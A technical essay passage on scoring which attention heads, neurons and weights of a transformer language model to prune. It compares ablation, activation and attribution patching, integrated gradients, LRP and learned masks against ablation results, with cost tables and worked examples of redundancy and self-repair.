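Δ(c) = L(c ← c̃) − L,

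where c ← c̃ means that the program overwrites c with a substitute c̃ during the run and lets every later part respond. The substitute is zero or the part's average output.

Δ(c) is the true effect of removing part c alone, for the chosen examples and substitute. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls interventions of this kind the gold standard for finding the parts behind a behaviour, but notes that the computation required grows in proportion to the number of parts. Scoring the 336 heads takes 336 × 128 = 43,008 forward passes (runs of the model from input to output), and scoring the neurons takes about 32 million.

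### Activation patching

Interpretability researchers often choose a substitute that isolates one piece of information. Take the prompt "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a coin to", which should continue with "Anna". Swapping the names gives a counterfactual prompt that should continue with "Tom". Activation patching runs the model on the first prompt but overwrites one part's output with its output on the second. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the effect as

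I(c) = M(x | c ← c(x′)) − M(x),

where x is the original prompt, x′ is the counterfactual one, and M is a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference in log-probability between the two names. The cost is the same as for ablation, plus one forward pass per counterfactual prompt to record its activations.

Kramár and colleagues score each part of the model separately at every token position. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, this gives 2.7 billion neuron scores in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Pruning removes a neuron at all positions, so an engineer would patch all positions together, which leaves about 2.6 million neurons to score.

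The choice of counterfactual matters more for compression than the number of positions. If a part gives the same output on both prompts, patching changes nothing and the part scores zero. A head that helps the model predict that a name comes next might score zero for this reason, even though deleting it could ruin the sentence. Patching between prompts therefore suits a researcher looking for the parts that tell the two names apart. When compressing a model, an engineer must also keep the shared parts, so zero or the average output is a safer substitute.

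### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate. It multiplies the change in a part's output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output:

Î(c) = (c̃ − c) · ∂L/∂c.

A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives ∂L/∂c for every part at once, so the compute required does not depend on the number of parts. With zero as the substitute, 128 examples take 128 forward and 128 backward passes. This is about as much compute as 384 forward passes, because a backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass. Ablating each head in turn would take about 112 times as much compute, and ablating each neuron about 84,000 times as much. Using counterfactual prompts instead of zero adds 128 forward passes. The method can score any internal activation, including a neuron, a head's output or a single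 attention weight.

A part of the model can raise the loss on one example and lower it on another. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of the estimated effect on each pair of prompts before averaging, so that opposite effects do not cancel out.

Kramár and colleagues found two ways in which attribution patching misses important parts of the model. One occurs where the model's response is nearly flat. When only one key varies, softmax reduces to a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Suppose a token's comparison score is 10 above its rival's, which gives it an attention weight of 0.99995, and a patch lowers that lead to 0. The attention weight falls by about 0.5. But the slope at the starting point is only 0.000045, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.00045, about a thousandth of the true change. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly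 and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The correction adds less than two forward passes per pair of prompts.

The other problem is that a part's direct and indirect effects can cancel. A part may raise the loss directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.98 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.02. If the gradient overestimates that reduction by 2%, the estimated total falls to 0.0004. One remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer, for a total of 3,584 passes with the example model and calibration set.

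Kramár and colleagues also recommend patching the highest-scoring parts directly to confirm that they matter. This catches false positives, which would only lead an engineer to keep a part that could have been removed. Giving an important part a low score does more harm, because the engineer then deletes it. To check for this second error, they propose patching random subsets of the low-scoring parts and using the results to put a statistical bound on how large any missed effect could be.

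### Gradient times weight

The same linear estimate works for weights. It keeps only the slope terms, gᵢδᵢ, from the Taylor series behind Optimal Brain Damage. Setting one weight to zero means δᵢ = −wᵢ for that weight and δ = 0 for the others, so the estimated change in the loss is

ΔL ≈ −gᵢwᵢ.

One forward and one backward pass per example give every weight in the model a score, and an engineer can add up the scores for a neuron, head or layer. The main practical difficulty is memory, because the gradient has one entry per weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, the gradient takes another 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, on top of the activations that a backward pass needs. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) describes this overhead as a problem that later refinements of the score have not solved.

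Pruning researchers used this quantity well before interpretability researchers did. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Mozer, who in 1988 proposed multiplying a layer's outputs by gates set to 1 and using the gradient at each gate as its importance. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a review, lists the gradient-weight product among several first-order pruning criteria. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2017 pruning paper for the linear approximation behind attribution patching.

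In some cases, the two fields compute the same number. Suppose a neuron has output a, and weight v_k carries it to output y_k of the next layer. The gradient for v_k is a·∂L/∂y_k. Summing v_k·∂L/∂v_k over all the neuron's outgoing weights gives

a · Σ v_k·∂L/∂y_k = a·∂L/∂a.

Apart from the sign, this is the attribution-patching estimate of the effect of setting the neuron to zero. (With several tokens, both sides are sums over token positions.) LLM-Pruner's group score for these outgoing weights is therefore the absolute value of an attribution-patching score.

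Interpretability research adds three choices to this shared formula: replacing a part with a counterfactual value other than zero, using a loss that measures performance on one task, and scoring a larger unit, such as an attention head, whose function a researcher can study. None of these requires understanding what the part does, so a pruning program can use any of them.

For groups of weights, the order of adding and squaring matters. Molchanov and colleagues consider both (Σ gw)² and Σ (gw)². If two weights have gw of 3 and −3, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 18. The first estimates the effect of removing both weights together, so opposite effects cancel, while the second treats each weight as if the engineer removed it alone. They found that the first tracked the real effect poorly for large groups. They square the estimates because removing a neuron can lower the loss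 as well as raise it. Squaring removes the sign, so an engineer who uses these scores will keep some neurons whose removal would improve the model.

### When the gradient is zero

The linear estimate can miss a large effect even in a model with one weight. Suppose the loss is (1 − w)² and training has reached the optimum, w = 1. The gradient, −2(1 − w), is then 0, so gradient times weight gives a score of 0. But setting the weight to zero raises the loss from 0 to 1.

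Adding the curvature term corrects the estimate. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the second-order score for a single weight as

−w·dL/dw + ½w²·d²L/dw².

The second derivative here is 2, so the score is 0 + ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, which is exact because the loss is quadratic. This is the Optimal Brain Damage score with the slope term restored.

The average gradient is rarely zero on calibration data, which, as *MoreauPruner* (2024) notes, comes from outside the training set. Even when it is zero, individual examples still have gradients, which cancel in the average. Squaring gw on each example before averaging preserves this information, while averaging first loses it. For a language model, whose loss is the negative log-probability of the text, the average squared gradient, called the Fisher information, approximates the curvature H if the model's predictions fit the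 data well. The average of (gw)² is then roughly H·w², twice the Optimal Brain Damage score, so it gives a rough second-order ranking without computing a second derivative.

A second-order correction also exists for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the linear estimate as

½ δᵀHδ + a remainder that grows with the cube of δ,

where δ = c̃ − c and H is the curvature of the measure with respect to the part's output. A program can obtain Hδ by differentiating the gradient a second time, without ever computing H in full. The curvature comes mostly from the later layers. Across three families of models it was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the part itself, with almost no correlation between the two. When δ is large, the correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang split the change into K steps and correct each one, which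 shrinks the bound on the error in proportion to 1/K².

This correction needs one forward pass and two backward passes for each part on each example. Patching the part directly needs only one forward pass and has no approximation error, so an engineer with a short list of doubtful heads would do better to ablate them.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients averages the slope over the whole path from the substitute to the actual value instead of using the slope at one end. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the formula, which for a single number c is

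IG(c) = (c − c̃) · ∫₀¹ ∂L/∂c dα, with the slope taken at c̃ + α(c − c̃).

In the one-weight example, w runs from 0 to 1 and the integral of −2(1 − α) is −1. This is the change in loss from adding the weight, so removing it raises the loss by 1. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over a few points. Ten points at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 give an estimated increase of 0.9, and fifty evenly spaced points give 0.98.

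The method's scores add up to the difference in loss between the two ends of the path, a property called completeness. If only one part moves along the path, its total score equals its ablation effect, so this version is a slow way to compute something a single forward pass would give. With ten steps, scoring the 336 heads one at a time would take 430,080 forward and backward passes, ten times as many runs as ablation needs. For models with at least 8 billion weights, this version takes about 25 GPU-days per task according to Zhang and Wang, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for their single-step correction.

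The version that needs less compute moves all the parts together and takes 1,280 forward and backward passes for the whole model, whether it scores activations or weights. Its scores no longer equal the individual ablation effects, which can be an advantage when parts duplicate one another. Suppose a unit's output is min(1, w₁ + w₂), both weights are 1, and the loss is 1 minus the output. Removing either weight alone changes nothing, so ablation scores both at 0, and the gradient and curvature are also 0. But removing both raises the loss to 1. If both weights grow together from 0 to 1, the output rises during the first half of the path and then stays flat, so each weight gets a score of 0.5. These scores give the engineer a reason not to delete both weights, though they don't show that one would be enough.

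### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a model output, such as the score of the predicted token, and divides it among the parts that produced it. It works backwards one layer at a time. Input i contributes z_ij = a_i·w_ij to unit j, where a_i is the input's value, and these contributions add up to z_j. If unit j has relevance R_j, the share that goes to input i is

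R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

For example, if a unit's inputs contribute 3 and −1, the total is 2. If the unit's relevance is 4, the inputs receive 6 and −2 in proportion to their contributions, and these shares add up to 4. When large contributions nearly cancel, the shares become much larger than the relevance being divided. Inputs contributing 3 and −2.99 would receive 1,200 and −1,196. *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Hatefi, Dreyer et al., 2025) adds a small constant ε, typically 10⁻⁶, to the absolute value of the total in the denominator. This prevents division by zero but hardly changes the shares in this example.

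The share that flows through a weight serves as the weight's own score, which Hatefi and colleagues write as

R_w = w_ij · (a_i·R_j / z_j).

The score equals gradient times weight if R_j/z_j equals the gradient of the output with respect to z_j, as it does in a linear network. LRP therefore differs from gradient times weight only in how it treats the non-linear steps. It usually passes relevance through a neuron's activation function unchanged, so relevance does not vanish where the function is flat. Attention needs further rules, which Hatefi and colleagues take from an extension called AttnLRP.

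LRP scores weights, neurons and heads with one forward pass and one modified backward pass per example. It estimates each part's share of an output, which may differ from the rise in loss after removing that part. On TinyLlama, a small open model, Hatefi and colleagues measured about 5 seconds per 2,048-token example for LRP and 1 second for Wanda, or about 11 minutes and 2 minutes for a calibration set of 128 examples. At 50% sparsity, the models they pruned with LRP answered slightly fewer questions correctly than those they pruned with Wanda.

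The table gives the passes needed to score the example model on 128 examples, not counting runs of the intact model for comparison.

| Score | All 336 heads | All 250,880 neurons | Practical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 43,008 forward | 32.1 million forward | Heads, MLP blocks, layers |
| Activation patching | 43,136 forward | 32.1 million forward | Heads, MLP blocks, layers |
| Attribution patching, substitute of zero | 128 forward, 128 backward | The same | Any activation |
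| Gradient times weight | 128 forward, 128 backward | The same | Weights and groups of weights |
| Integrated gradients, all parts together, 10 steps | 1,280 forward, 1,280 backward | The same | Activations or weights |
| LRP | 128 forward, 128 modified backward | The same | Weights, neurons, heads |

### Learned masks

All these methods score each part, and the engineer then removes the lowest-scoring ones. The engineer can instead search for a good set of parts directly by training a mask, which assigns each part a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's weights stay fixed. In the example with two interchangeable weights, a penalty on the number of weights kept would favour a mask that keeps one and drops the other.

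Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, apply masks to edges, the connections from one part's output to a later part's input. The input to part i becomes

Σⱼ [ z_ji·y_j + (1 − z_ji)·ỹ_j ],

where y_j is the output of part j on the original prompt, ỹ_j is its output on a counterfactual prompt, and z_ji is the mask for the edge. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the predictions of the full and masked models, which is zero when they are identical, plus a term that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target.

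Gradient descent cannot train masks that are strictly 0 or 1, so Bhaskar and colleagues draw each mask value at random from a distribution with an adjustable parameter. They stretch the draws to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clip them to between 0 and 1, so that many land exactly on 0 or 1. After training, they use a threshold to set each mask value to 0 or 1.

The method was compared with ACDC and edge attribution patching on the two-names task in GPT-2 small. ACDC uses a greedy search, ablating each edge to test whether it can be removed. Edge attribution patching ranks all the edges with the linear formula. Each of the three methods ran on one H100 GPU and removed about 96.6% of the edges.

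| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a divergence of 0.69, so both rankings of individual edges did worse than guessing at this sparsity. The three methods were much closer on simpler tasks. Edge Pruning's running time barely grew with more examples because Bhaskar and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed.

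They also used 32 H100s to apply the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3,872,820 edges. The task was to decide whether expressions such as "(not False) and True" are true. A circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included solved examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model.

Removing 99.97% of the edges shrinks the model by far less than 99.97%, because an edge has no weights of its own and running the circuit still requires the removed parts' outputs on the counterfactual prompt. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, counted which parts of GPT-2 small lost all their connections under Edge Pruning. Across three tasks, 43 to 75% of the heads did, but no MLP blocks or MLP neurons did.

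Haider and colleagues therefore put masks on the parts themselves. Every block, head and neuron gets a mask m, and its output becomes m·h + (1 − m)·h̃, where h comes from the original prompt and h̃ from the counterfactual one. Their loss is

(1 − λ)(L_faith + L_task) + λ·Σ L₀(mᵢ).

L_faith is the KL divergence from the full model, L_task penalizes too small a margin between the right and wrong answers, and L₀(mᵢ) is the probability that mask i is not zero. Raising λ removes more parts. If the mask for a block ends at zero, the program also removes everything inside that block.

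On the two-names task, the method removed 76.4% of GPT-2's heads and half its MLP blocks while keeping accuracy at 95.8%. The circuit matched the full model's predictions less closely than Edge Pruning's circuit did, with a KL divergence of 0.466 compared with 0.169. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method removed 91% of the heads and 28.1% of the MLP blocks on the same task, using a single 40-gigabyte GPU.

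Training the masks for GPT-2 took 350 seconds and 6.3 gigabytes of memory. Haider and colleagues list 2,756 seconds and 33.4 gigabytes for Edge Pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues' earlier paper reports the same time to the second, so Haider and colleagues may have copied it, and the two methods may have been timed on different hardware.

These circuits are closer to a compressed model, but a removed part still supplies its output from the counterfactual prompt, whereas a pruned model would have zero or a stored average there. Haider and colleagues avoid zero because training might then find a new way to do the task instead of revealing the original mechanism. For compression, a new solution is acceptable if it works on held-out examples, so mask training should use the substitute that the final model will contain.

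DiscoGP, another mask method, does use zero, and it learns masks for individual weights as well as edges. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes its three aims: the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour, the rest of the model should perform poorly without it, and the circuit should be small. The second aim works against compression because, when two heads do the same job, the circuit must contain both to make the rest of the model fail, even though a compressed model needs only one. *IBCircuit* (2026) learns weights for the model's components without the need to design counterfactual prompts, which would help with capabilities that have no obvious matched pair of prompts.

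An engineer can also use a quick-to-compute score to narrow the search before training masks. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, first discard the edges that attribution patching scores lowest, using a lenient threshold, and then run Edge Pruning on the rest. On the two-names task in GPT-2 small, this took 1,579 seconds instead of 2,921, with almost the same KL divergence (0.188 and 0.190). Attribution patching alone took 4 seconds, but at high sparsity it dropped some of the heads that stop other heads from copying the wrong name. These heads work together and score low individually. In the combined method, the lenient threshold left them in, and the mask training then kept them. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model and had not tuned the threshold, so an engineer would have to find a safe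 one for each new capability.

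## Checking the scores against ablation

An engineer can test importance scores by ablating parts and measuring the loss, which raises three separate questions:

- Does the score match the effect of ablating the same part?
- Does that ablation give a similar result on different examples?
- Do the effects of ablating parts one at a time predict the effect of ablating them together?

A score can do well on one of these and badly on another. Compression removes many parts at once, so its result depends on their joint effect, which is the hardest to predict from scores for single parts.

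### How well scores match single ablations

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) compared several scores with an "oracle" ranking, which they got by ablating every part in turn. They removed whole feature maps from image-recognition networks. A feature map is the output of one filter and plays a role like that of an MLP neuron. Their gradient score multiplies a feature map by its gradient and takes the absolute value, so it is attribution patching with zero as the substitute.

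The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each score and the oracle, computed within layers. The correlation is 1 when two scores put the parts in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

| Network and images | Magnitude | Optimal Brain Damage | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
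| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Magnitude matched the oracle as well as the gradient score did on ImageNet, a broad collection of photographs, but much less well on birds and flowers. Molchanov and colleagues made the bird and flower networks by fine-tuning general ones, so the sizes of the weights may still have reflected the general task. An engineer who wants to keep one capability of a general model is in a similar position, which is a reason to prefer scores that use data from the task that the engineer cares about.

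Comparing parts in different layers is harder. For VGG-16 on birds, the gradient score's correlation with ablation fell from 0.73 within layers to 0.14 across the whole network. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer restored the correlation to 0.73. On ImageNet, however, magnitude reached 0.67 across layers and the rescaled gradient score only 0.55. A good match within layers therefore doesn't justify ranking parts from all layers together.

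Molchanov and colleagues (2019) reported that squared gradient scores had correlations with ablation results of 0.93 to nearly 1.00 across layers in three larger ImageNet networks. These correlations were high partly because the scores distinguished important layers from unimportant ones. Within layers, the correlations averaged 0.85 to 0.97, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for magnitude.

They also found that a small change in where they computed the score could make it much less accurate. In ResNet-18, moving the measurement point from just after a normalization step to just before it cut the correlation for one set of layers from 0.955 to 0.275. During training, this step rescales every feature map to a standard spread. Slightly shrinking a map before the step therefore changes almost nothing downstream, so the gradient is close to zero, even though deleting the map would remove its information.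 Transformers normalize a token's whole vector instead of each unit separately, so this error should affect the scores of single neurons less.

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with direct patching of attention heads in language models. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error was 7% to 69% of the range of true effects across 14 combinations of model and task. It was 15% to 22% on the two-names task and 42% to 69% on factual recall. One head in GPT-2 had the 7th largest effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th and underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

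That mistake would matter less to an engineer removing the bottom 10% of heads than to a researcher listing the top 20. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a head in 27th place would stay. The dangerous errors are those that put important parts near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues found such errors in Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, but only for a small minority of the important parts. Errors from cancelling effects tended to occur on particular pairs of prompts, so averaging over many prompts reduced them.

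A few exact measurements can remove much of the remaining error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Its method measures a few well-chosen components directly on each prompt and uses the errors it finds to correct the estimates for the rest. Because these errors recur, an engineer can also keep a list of components whose scores have been wrong before and ablate those first.

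### Gradient norms in small transformers

Some pruning methods score a part by the size of its gradient alone. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) tested this score on small transformers with four layers of four heads each, plus four MLP blocks, for a total of 20 parts to rank. Ye trained the models to either reverse or sort lists of three to seven integers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven.

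For each part, Ye averaged the norm of the gradient over 50 batches, divided it by the square root of the number of weights, and compared the result with the drop in accuracy after mean ablation. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 over nine random seeds on reversal and 0.27 over ten seeds on sorting. Zero ablation gave similar figures, 0.73 and 0.34, so the correlation on sorting was weak with either kind of ablation.

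These figures apply to the gradient norm, not to gradient times weight. The norm measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a part's weights. It does not account for how far those weights are from zero, so it does not estimate the effect of removing them. Ye's gradients also came from the loss, while the ablations measured accuracy, and this difference alone could lower the correlation.

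On sorting, the average gradient norm of the heads was 0.172 in the second layer and 0.052 in the fourth. Heads in the second layer often ranked higher by gradient than by ablation, and heads in the fourth layer often ranked lower. Rescaling the scores within each layer, as Molchanov and colleagues did, would remove the difference in average size, but Ye did not do this.

The correlation on sorting ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across seeds. With 20 parts, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so the seed at −0.18 is weak evidence that the gradient norm was misleading in that model. The low average over ten seeds is better evidence that the gradient norm was a poor guide to single ablations on this task.

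### Choosing the ablation

A score can agree with one kind of ablation and disagree with another, because the substitute value affects the ranking as well as the size of the effects. Li and Janson compared several kinds on the two-names task in GPT-2 small. Their reference was activation patching from a prompt with different names, which they call counterfactual ablation. The rankings from other methods had these correlations with it:

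| Substitute for the part's output | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 |
| Average output | 0.825 |
| Output on another random input (resampling) | 0.828 |
| The constant that raises the loss least (optimal ablation) | 0.907 |

Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best earlier measure of the information a part of the model carries. For compression, as with mask training, the right replacement for an ablated part is the one the finished model will contain, either zero or a stored constant.

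Stored constants take almost no space, because the constants for all the heads removed from a block can be summed into one vector. The average output is easy to compute, and Li and Janson find the optimal constant by gradient descent.

If an engineer scores heads with mean ablation but then deletes them without storing their average outputs, the model tested differs from the one released. A head whose output is nearly the same for every input can score close to zero under mean ablation, yet deleting it can do serious damage because later layers depend on that constant. The optimal constant for one head is fitted with all the others present, so the engineer should fit the constants again after choosing the full set to remove.

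### Whether a single ablation is repeatable

A score cannot reliably match an ablation effect that changes between sets of examples. To measure repeatability, a researcher can split the examples in half, score every part of the model on each half and correlate the two rankings. Mishra did this for MLP neurons in the 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using the loss on the chain of thought.

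| Neurons in each group | Split-half rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The correlation stayed above 0.8 for larger groups but was close to zero for single neurons, so a neuron's rank on one half barely predicted its rank on the other. The correlation of −0.366 for groups of three has no obvious meaning and suggests that the figures for small groups are themselves noisy.

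Both halves together give a more reliable score than either half alone. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction from psychological testing, estimates the full set's reliability as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the split-half correlation. The estimate is 0.88 for groups of 100 neurons and 0.11 for single neurons.

The effects of single neurons were also too small to measure well. To estimate the smallest effect that could be measured, Mishra perturbed the model by about the size of a rounding error, which changed the loss by 0.0001. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of that. More examples would reduce the noise from the choice of text, but measuring an effect this small may also need more precision than the 16-bit arithmetic Mishra used.

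It is unclear whether Mishra measured these effects by ablation. The paper describes the experiment as ablating groups of neurons, but its limitations section lists attribution patching as the estimator for neurons. On a sample spread across the ranking, those estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablation effects. Estimation error may therefore explain part of the low repeatability for single neurons. The practical advice is the same either way, because an engineer with 250,880 neurons to score would normally use an estimator too.

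If the estimate and the ablation use the same examples, they can agree closely because both reflect the peculiarities of those examples, even though neither would hold on new text. An engineer can avoid this by computing the scores on half of the examples and ablating on the other half. The ablation's reliability then limits how high the correlation can go. With a reliability of 0.88, even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about √0.88, or 0.94, and with a reliability of 0.11 it would reach about 0.33.

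### Single parts with very large effects

Removing a typical neuron has an effect too small to measure, but a few individual weights can be essential. Yu and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024) that removing a single weight could raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy on question-answering tests to the level of guessing.

Mishra saw something similar with attention heads. Removing one selected head cut accuracy on GSM8K from 60.4% to 2.6% in the distilled 1.5B model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the distilled 7B model. Mishra draws no conclusion from this, because the comparison included only three randomly chosen early-layer heads in each model. In the 1.5B model, removing any one of these changed accuracy by less than five points. In the 7B model, removing one of them lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, so the selected head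 may not be unusual there. The test also did not distinguish a loss of reasoning from a failure to write the answer in a recognizable form.

These findings are compatible with the neuron results because a rank correlation gives every part equal weight. It can be near zero when a handful of parts have huge, repeatable effects and the other 250,000 are indistinguishable. Whether the compressed model works still depends on that handful. A random sample will probably miss them, since a sample of 100 of the model's 250,880 neurons has a 0.04% chance of including any particular one. Ablating the whole set that the engineer plans to delete will reveal an essential part if the set contains one.

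### Redundant and opposing parts

Even exact and repeatable single ablations can mispredict the joint effect. The difference for two parts A and B is their interaction,

Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B),

where Δ is the rise in loss from removing the parts in brackets. The interaction is zero if the effects simply add.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and its loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is its lead for the correct answer. Parts A and B each contribute 6 to the lead, so m = 12 and the loss is practically zero. Removing either part leaves a lead of 6 and raises the loss by 0.0025. Removing both leaves no lead and raises the loss by 0.693, about 140 times the sum of the separate effects. Because A and B are redundant, you can't predict the large effect of removing both from the small effects of removing each one alone.

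Now suppose that part A adds 5 to an output, part B subtracts 5, and the correct output is 0. The loss is the squared error, so it is 0 with both parts present. Removing either part alone raises the loss to 25, so the separate effects add up to 50. Removing both leaves the output at 0 and the loss unchanged. A method based on single ablations would therefore keep both parts, although the model needs neither.

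Redundancy is the more serious problem for compression because it leads an engineer to delete something the model needs, whereas missing an opposing pair only wastes part of the budget.

Optimal Brain Damage leaves out the cross terms of the Taylor series, which represent interactions between two parts. Zhang and Wang point out that the number of computations needed to measure all of these terms grows with the square of the number of parts. The example model's 336 heads form 56,280 pairs, and ablating every pair on 128 examples would take 7.2 million forward passes. Its neurons form about 31 billion pairs.

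Even ablating pairs can miss parts that matter together. If three parts each contribute 6 to the lead, removing any two raises the loss by only 0.0025, and the loss rises sharply only when all three are removed.

*OrthoReg* (2020), a paper on image networks, notes that adding up the importance of separate filters assumes they are independent. However, several studies of these networks have found that outputs within a layer are highly correlated, while outputs from different layers are less alike. Removing many parts from one layer may therefore be riskier than the sum of their scores implies. In a transformer, where every part writes to the same residual stream, redundancy can also extend across layers.

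### Measurements of joint effects

Ye measured redundancy directly in the sorting models, using parts that ranked at least six places higher by gradient norm than by single ablation. Removing these parts one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them all together lowered it by 43.8 points.

Ye describes the joint effect as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict. This ratio divides the joint effect, 43.8 points, by the average separate effect, 3.1 points. If the effects added, removing several parts would cause damage equal to the sum of their separate effects. Ye does not state how many parts each joint ablation removed. With two parts, the sum would be 6.2 points and the ratio about 7. Ye counts 35 such attention heads across the ten seeds, an average of 3.5 per model. With that average, the sum would be about 10.9 points and the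 ratio about 4.

The joint effect was still far larger than the sum of the separate effects, but it varied widely between models. In two seeds, the joint ablation reduced accuracy to zero, although the separate effects averaged only −0.5 and 2.7 points. In another seed, the separate effects averaged 9.0 points and the joint effect was only 14.0, which is less than the sum if the ablation removed two parts.

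Ye attributes the excess to parts that compensate for one another. Measuring accuracy can also produce an excess without any compensation. Suppose the correct token leads its rival by 3 and two parts each contribute 2 to that lead. Removing one part leaves the answer correct and removing both makes it wrong, even though their contributions to the lead add exactly. Measuring the lead as well as accuracy would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, a compressed model without both parts would get the answer wrong.

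Mishra reports a mismatch in the opposite direction. Removing a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the effects of removing each neuron alone summed to a decrease in all 50. The median group effect was also only about a tenth the size of the summed effects.

Mishra concludes that the effects of single neurons cancel. That follows only if the single effects were measured accurately by ablation. If they came from attribution patching, the result has a simpler explanation. Attribution patching is linear, so its estimate for a group always equals the sum of its estimates for the members. Comparing that sum with the effect of ablating the group would measure the error of the linear estimate for a large change, not how the true single effects combine.

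Direct ablation would not settle this either, because the typical single effect was below the measurement floor. Random errors would partly cancel in a sum of 100 scores, but a small bias in one direction would add up, which could explain why all 50 sums were negative. The experiment does show that the sums of these scores could not predict even the direction of the group's effect.

Measuring the effect of each single ablation more accurately can also make it a worse guide to choosing a good set. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) selected features from cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to stand in for a model's MLPs and break their computation into many features, each active on only some inputs. Replacing a single feature's activation often had no effect, which Chen and colleagues attribute to redundancy and compensation. On average, only 185 features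 in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any measurable effect, so single replacements could not rank the rest.

The table shows the KL divergence from the original Llama model on the two-names task after keeping 50 or 200 feature activations per prompt. Lower is better.

| Selection rule | 50 kept | 200 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Single replacements | 1.26 | 1.22 |
| Gradient estimates | 1.33 | 0.85 |
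| Gradient estimates plus interactions | 1.22 | 0.85 |

Single replacements did slightly better than gradient estimates when choosing 50 features, but much worse when choosing 200. A gradient can still distinguish between features that have no measurable effect when removed one at a time. The third rule added a bonus for features near the cut-off that worked well together with features already selected. Chen and colleagues computed this by comparing how much of the behaviour a pair recovered with the sum of what each feature recovered alone, sampling eight partners per feature. The bonus helped when choosing 50 features and made no difference when choosing 200.

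One rescued feature responded to words beginning with "J". It strengthened a later feature that detected given names, and it overlapped with another that responded specifically to "Jacob". A feature can therefore complement some features and duplicate others, so no single score can give its value in every possible set of features.

### Self-repair

Redundant parts may both contribute before an ablation, whereas in self-repair, later parts change what they do in response to the ablation and make up some of the loss. For example, a later head might write the correct name only if no earlier head has written it. Normalization can have a similar but weaker effect. The model rescales the residual stream before each block, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger.

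Self-repair can make a part's direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving a small total effect. Kramár and colleagues give figures for three neurons whose importance plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. The direct effect was 12.2 times the total effect for one neuron and 5.35 times for another. If the direct and total effects had the same sign, later layers offset 92% and 81% of the direct effect, respectively. The third neuron had no direct effect, so such cancellation cannot explain its low score. Across all neurons with a direct connection to the output, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so such strong offsetting was not typical.

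For a single removal, the total effect is the right measure, because the compressed model keeps the later parts and benefits from their response. This reasoning fails if the engineer removes those later parts too. A backup head may do little on ordinary text and score near zero, so it is likely to be deleted along with the head it backs up. Recomputing the scores after each round of pruning can prevent this, because the backup head becomes active and its score rises once the first head is gone.

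### Whether recomputing the scores helps

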